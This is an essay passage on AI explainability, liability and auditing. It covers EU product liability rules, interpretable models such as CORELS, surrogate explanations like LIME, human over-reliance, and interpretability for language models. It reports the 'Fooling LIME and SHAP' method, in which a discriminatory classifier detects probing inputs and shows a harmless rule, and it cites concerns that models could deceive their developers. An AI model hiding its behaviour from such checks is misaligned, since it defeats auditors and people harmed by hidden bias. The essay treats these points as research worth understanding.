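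In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to deal with this. It would have let courts order companies to disclose documents and logs. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a proven fault caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

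A new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, remains in place. It covers products that go on sale from December 9, 2026, and counts software as a product. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If a company fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to prove otherwise.

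Under these rules, if a heart monitor's AI software failed to raise an alarm, the patient would not have to explain what happened inside the model, and the manufacturer would bear the consequences of being unable to explain it. This supports Newman's fourth premise, because the remedy doesn't depend on an explanation. But the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. Discrimination or purely financial loss alone does not qualify. The refused borrower, the English students and Loomis would get nothing from it, so the EU has updated liability for AI without covering the kinds of harm that Newman writes about.

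### Outside auditors

Newman's other remedy, independent auditing, has recently gained support in the United States. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX met officials in December 2026 to discuss an AI accord they had signed, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding".

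Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January. Oddly, this means the companies are due to choose their auditors before they have agreed on the standards for their controls. An auditor whom the company selects and pays also has a reason to be lenient, unless the standards or a regulator give that auditor some protection.

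## Whether trustworthy AI needs explanations at all

The EU's new product liability rules can make a company pay for harm that nobody can explain. Whether people can reasonably trust a system they cannot explain is a separate question, and Newman leaves it partly open. In the Brookings essay, Newman is more certain that trust requires understanding than that it requires explanation techniques. The understanding Newman describes is of "how a model behaves and where its use is appropriate". The invented lender could learn much of this from testing. It might find, for example, that its model predicts repayment well for salaried workers and badly for the self-employed, without knowing how the model reaches its decision on any one application.

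### Models that people can read

People can also understand a system without explanation techniques if its model is simple enough to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should build such models when the stakes are high. Rudin treats an explanation of a black box as a second model that approximates the first. If the explanation matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box, so the explanation must sometimes be wrong, and its readers can't tell when. For example, an explanation that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time is wrong about one decision in ten.

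Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the program that scored Loomis, which uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a much shorter model from Florida data. It predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, the two models have similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. CORELS finds its rules by making this sum as small as possible:

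share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds another rule only when the rule removes at least one percentage point of error.

A short model also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1 percent of answers, the chance that a form with 130 answers contains at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 percent. For the three facts the short model needs (age, sex and prior offences), the chance is about 3 percent.

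Readable rules can still be unfair. These predict arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, and no arrest for a 30-year-old with three prior offences. A defence lawyer could quickly spot this and argue about it in court, which Loomis's lawyers had no chance to do, but somebody would still have to change the rules.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, as many engineers believe, at least for tables of meaningful entries such as age and income. On a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on the same data, and Rudin's team gained more by studying the results and correcting the data.

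Other comparisons suggest that interpretable models sometimes perform slightly worse than opaque ones. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and an interpretable model 0.900. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models did better by a limited margin, and a study of public policy problems that found no direct trade-off between interpretability and performance.

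Rudin has proposed banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well, but a company could escape that ban by pointing to a difference as small as 0.017. Rudin's weaker proposal would make companies report how accurate an interpretable model would be. This looks more workable, because a regulator could then ask whether the black box's extra accuracy is worth having.

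Readable models also take more work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train. A company that charges for each prediction also has little reason to sell a model made of three rules, because a judge could copy the rules and use them without paying.

Newman comes close to Rudin's position when she suggests that avoiding deep learning may be better for some high-stakes decisions. Rudin goes further and would make companies justify using a black box. If either is right, many decisions about loans or criminal sentences need to be understandable but don't need explanation techniques. The argument is weaker for images, where Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains and that interpretability is much harder to define.

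### Explanations from a second model

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, share Rudin's suspicion of imitations and ask how useful they are to the people who receive them. They imagine a law school that admits students based on college grades and an admissions test, and fit two models to 150 made-up applicants. A straight-line rule makes nine mistakes and a small neural network makes six. The network's admission boundary is a curve, so the school explains it with a straight line that runs close to the curve for typical applicants. For someone with a test score of 175, the line puts the required grade average at about 3.0, but the network requires about 3.4. A rejected applicant who trusted the explanation could spend a year preparing and be rejected again.

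LIME, a widely used technique, draws a new line for each applicant. Babic and Cohen think this makes the problem worse, because two applicants who compare letters will find that the school gave them different rules. They call such explanations "insincere-by-design".

That seems too harsh. A curve has different slopes at different points, so two letters can weight the test differently and both be accurate. The problem arises when a letter gives the weights without the range over which they hold. A lender can also skip the imitation and rerun its real model with 2,500 dollars more income. If the model now approves the loan, the advice is true of the model, at least until the lender updates it. There is also some evidence that imitations lose little on average. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, a predictor built from the explanations alone reached an AUC of 0.895,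 close to the interpretable model's 0.900. But that average doesn't show whether the explanation is accurate for the applicant with the 175.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, raises a different objection, which Babic and Cohen discuss. She argues that a bank that refuses a loan owes the applicant reasons that would justify the refusal, and that these need not be the reasons that produced it. Babic and Cohen answer with the example of a judge who gives Black defendants harsher sentences and always cites their lack of remorse. Lack of remorse is an acceptable reason for each sentence, but the judge never applies it to white defendants. This is a strong reply, since only the real reason would reveal the discrimination.

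They conclude that the law should not treat explanations of this kind as a source of transparency. They also oppose requiring interpretable models everywhere, because that would hold back innovation too much, but they tentatively accept a ban on opaque models where democratic freedoms or procedural justice are at stake. That seems to cover a case like Loomis's.

### Testing instead of explaining

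If explanations are unreliable and readable models are sometimes less accurate, one alternative is to test a black-box model thoroughly and use it if it works. Rozario and Čevora (2023), in *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for*, compare this with medicine. New drugs go through staged trials, doctors continue to monitor them afterwards, and patients accept some drugs whose workings nobody can explain. Rozario and Čevora still want companies to share data and code so that outsiders can repeat the tests. They work at a consultancy, and report that some of their clients preferred a much less accurate explanation to the model itself because the explanation was simple and confirmed what they already believed.

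*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) summarises and then criticises several philosophers' arguments against requiring explanations. Alex John London argues that putting explainability ahead of accuracy can harm patients by leaving their diseases undiagnosed. Durán and Jongsma argue that, besides a good test score, experts need grounds for thinking that the output bears on the decision. A program that rated criminality from photographs of faces would therefore fail however well it scored. Krishnan adds that organisations can find discrimination by comparing results between groups, without looking inside the model.

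The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a drug trial measures what happens to patients, while an accuracy test measures only the model's answers. In most high-stakes settings, a person then decides what to do with those answers.

### What accuracy leaves out

Buijsman mainly argues that accurate systems can lead people to bad decisions. In one study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Those whose system was 85 percent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 percent accurate, apparently because they relied on it and made less effort.

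People also ignore good advice. In another experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, saw the answer of a system that was right 86 percent of the time, and could then change their minds. They scored 53.9 percent, against 55.5 percent for people without the system, and kept their own answer in 72 percent of disagreements. (The figures are puzzling, since those who gave way in the other 28 percent should usually have gained from it.)

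It is less clear that explanations help. In most experiments, feature importance scores and counterfactuals have made little or no difference to people's decisions. Buijsman replies that these explanations didn't help participants predict the system's outputs either, so participants still didn't understand the system. Buijsman concludes that the experiments don't show what real understanding would do. That may be right, but it makes the claim that explanations help hard to test, because someone can always say that a failed explanation wasn't a real one.

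Better evidence comes from a few studies in which researchers designed explanations to make the system's answers easy to check. These explanations reduced over-reliance. In another study, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and their reliance didn't fall when its answers got worse.

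Set against the case for testing, the reasons for wanting explanations fare roughly as follows.

| Reason for wanting an explanation | Can something else do the job? |
| --- | --- |
| Knowing that a system is usually right | Yes, testing |
| Finding discrimination | Largely, by comparing results between groups |
| Correcting the system's faults | Partly, by looking for patterns in its mistakes |
| Knowing when to overrule an output | Not reliably, though common explanation techniques don't do it reliably either |
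| Disputing the reasoning behind a decision | No |
| Planning around the rules | For the system as a whole, but not for one person's decision |

The strongest remaining reasons for explaining AI decisions concern the people affected by them, who were not receiving explanations, according to the interview studies. Buijsman thinks current techniques cannot meet these people's needs when a system is opaque, and concludes that organisations should be able to explain the final decision even if they can't explain the AI. For instance, one health insurer's system automatically pays claims that score high enough and sends the rest to an employee, who judges them without any AI advice. Every refusal therefore comes from someone who can give reasons for it.

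The hypothetical lender could do the same by letting its model approve loans but never refuse them, leaving the remaining applications to a loan officer. This arrangement is attractive, but the officer would know that the model had not approved these applications and might treat them with suspicion. It also saves little work when most applications fail, and it depends on staff who decide well without the model's help.

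### When explanations do harm

Newman lists three main risks of explanations: they can mislead, leak private data or help someone copy a model. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) illustrates all three with invented cases. In one, a bank tells a woman that she would have got a loan if she had earned more, been in her job longer and asked for less. This is true of the model, but it leaves out that she would also have got the loan if she were a man.

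Companies have plenty of room to choose which explanation they give. Rozario and Čevora cite research showing that common techniques can disagree even about whether an input raised or lowered the output, and that most developers settle such disagreements arbitrarily, for example by using their favourite technique. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues deceived two techniques that work by feeding a model many artificially altered cases. They built a classifier that judged real defendants by race but switched to a harmless rule when it detected altered cases, and the explanations then pointed to the harmless rule. The experiment shows that a dishonest company could hide discrimination behind an explanation, but not how often any company does.

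Explanations can leak private information even when the company is honest. Martens and colleagues imagine a hospital technician who keeps asking for explanations of one patient's diagnosis. Each answer reveals another detail, until the technician recognises the patient as a colleague who carries a high-risk gene.

The lender's letter shows how easily a simple model can be copied. It gave contributions of −40 for income and −30 for late payments. Suppose it also said that the average applicant earns $60,000 and has half a late payment. The refused applicant earns $50,000, which is $10,000 less, so each thousand dollars adds −40 ÷ −10 = 4 points. The applicant has one late payment, which is half a payment more than average, so each late payment lowers the score by 30 ÷ 0.5 = 60 points. The applicant scored 440, so the starting value is 440 − (4 × 50) + 60 = 300. One letter is enough to work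 out the whole formula, though copying a deep learning model would take far more letters.

These risks fall on different people. A misleading explanation hurts whoever relies on it, and a leak hurts the patient. Copying mainly hurts the company, and an applicant may be better off knowing the formula. Companies often object that people who know the rules will game them. Rudin answers that if a credit score measures the right things, people who raise their scores should become better borrowers. This answer works less well for fraud detection, where a criminal who learns that round sums look suspicious will steal 497 dollars instead of 500.

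### Large language models

Newman's essay predates ChatGPT and deals mostly with systems that produce a score or a label. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) describe asking ChatGPT to summarise one of their own papers. ChatGPT invented the authors' names and added a third part to their two-part framework, an error that one of them nearly missed. They could not find out why it made these mistakes, because the model runs on OpenAI's servers. Access to its parameters would not help most people anyway, since similar models have hundreds of billions of them. Ehsan and Riedl point out that a student who wants help with homework cannot use a description of what activates neuron 2142.

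Rudin's remedy is not available for chatbots, since nobody has a three-rule model that can summarise a paper. Chatbots are also harder to test. A lender can check its predictions against who repaid, but a chatbot can be asked an unlimited range of questions, many without a single right answer.

Ehsan and Riedl suggest helping users without showing them how the model works. A tool could split a question into smaller ones whose answers the user can check, or show what colleagues did with similar advice. In their example, a salesman who sees that more than 65 percent of his peers rejected the AI's suggested price has good reason to hesitate. He also learns something about where the model's use is appropriate, which is part of what Newman wanted.

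Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to read the model itself, by recording the numbers inside it as it processes text and looking for patterns that go with a recognisable idea. They then strengthen or weaken a pattern and check whether the output changes as they expect. Feature importance works from outside, by changing the inputs and watching the output. In a deep learning version of the lender's model, feature importance might show that a late payment lowered an applicant's score by 30 points. Reading the model might show that it first combines late payments with the applicant's address into a general measure of unreliability. Buijsman considers this work closer to real explanation and promising for repairing faults, but warns that the parts of a model interact so much that changing one can have unexpected effects.

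Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability research has to catch up with AI's capabilities. He expected extremely powerful systems within a few years and thought it unacceptable for people to remain so ignorant of how they work. He warned that a model might learn to deceive its developers in ways that are hard to catch from its behaviour, and that examining its internals, as a brain scan does for a person, might reveal the deception. Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

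Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that any method would become that reliable. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda pointed out that interpretability tools make errors and that failing to find deception does not prove there is none. Nanda still wanted the research, but as one safeguard among several. This is close to Newman's view of explainability, but Nanda was worried about a model that misleads its own developers, while the developers in Newman's essay mostly understand more than everyone else.

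### One characteristic among seven

By 2023 Newman was treating explainability as one item on a long list. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, one of which covers both explainability and interpretability. The other six are reliability, safety, resilience to attacks and failures, transparency and accountability, privacy protection, and fairness.

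*Five Takeaways from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (Newman, 2023) describes a taxonomy from the Berkeley center that lists 150 properties of trustworthy AI and matches them to the stages of a system's life at which they matter most. No explanation could supply some of these properties, such as the ability to opt out.

According to NIST, building trustworthy AI means balancing seven characteristics. That suggests a system could make up for weak explainability with strength elsewhere, as the defenders of testing would like, but the list alone isn't enough to determine how much weakness is acceptable in a loan decision or a diagnosis. Newman doesn't treat testing as a substitute for explainability either. According to the 2023 article, technical evaluation is also insufficient unless the organisation doing it already has a structure for managing the risks it finds.
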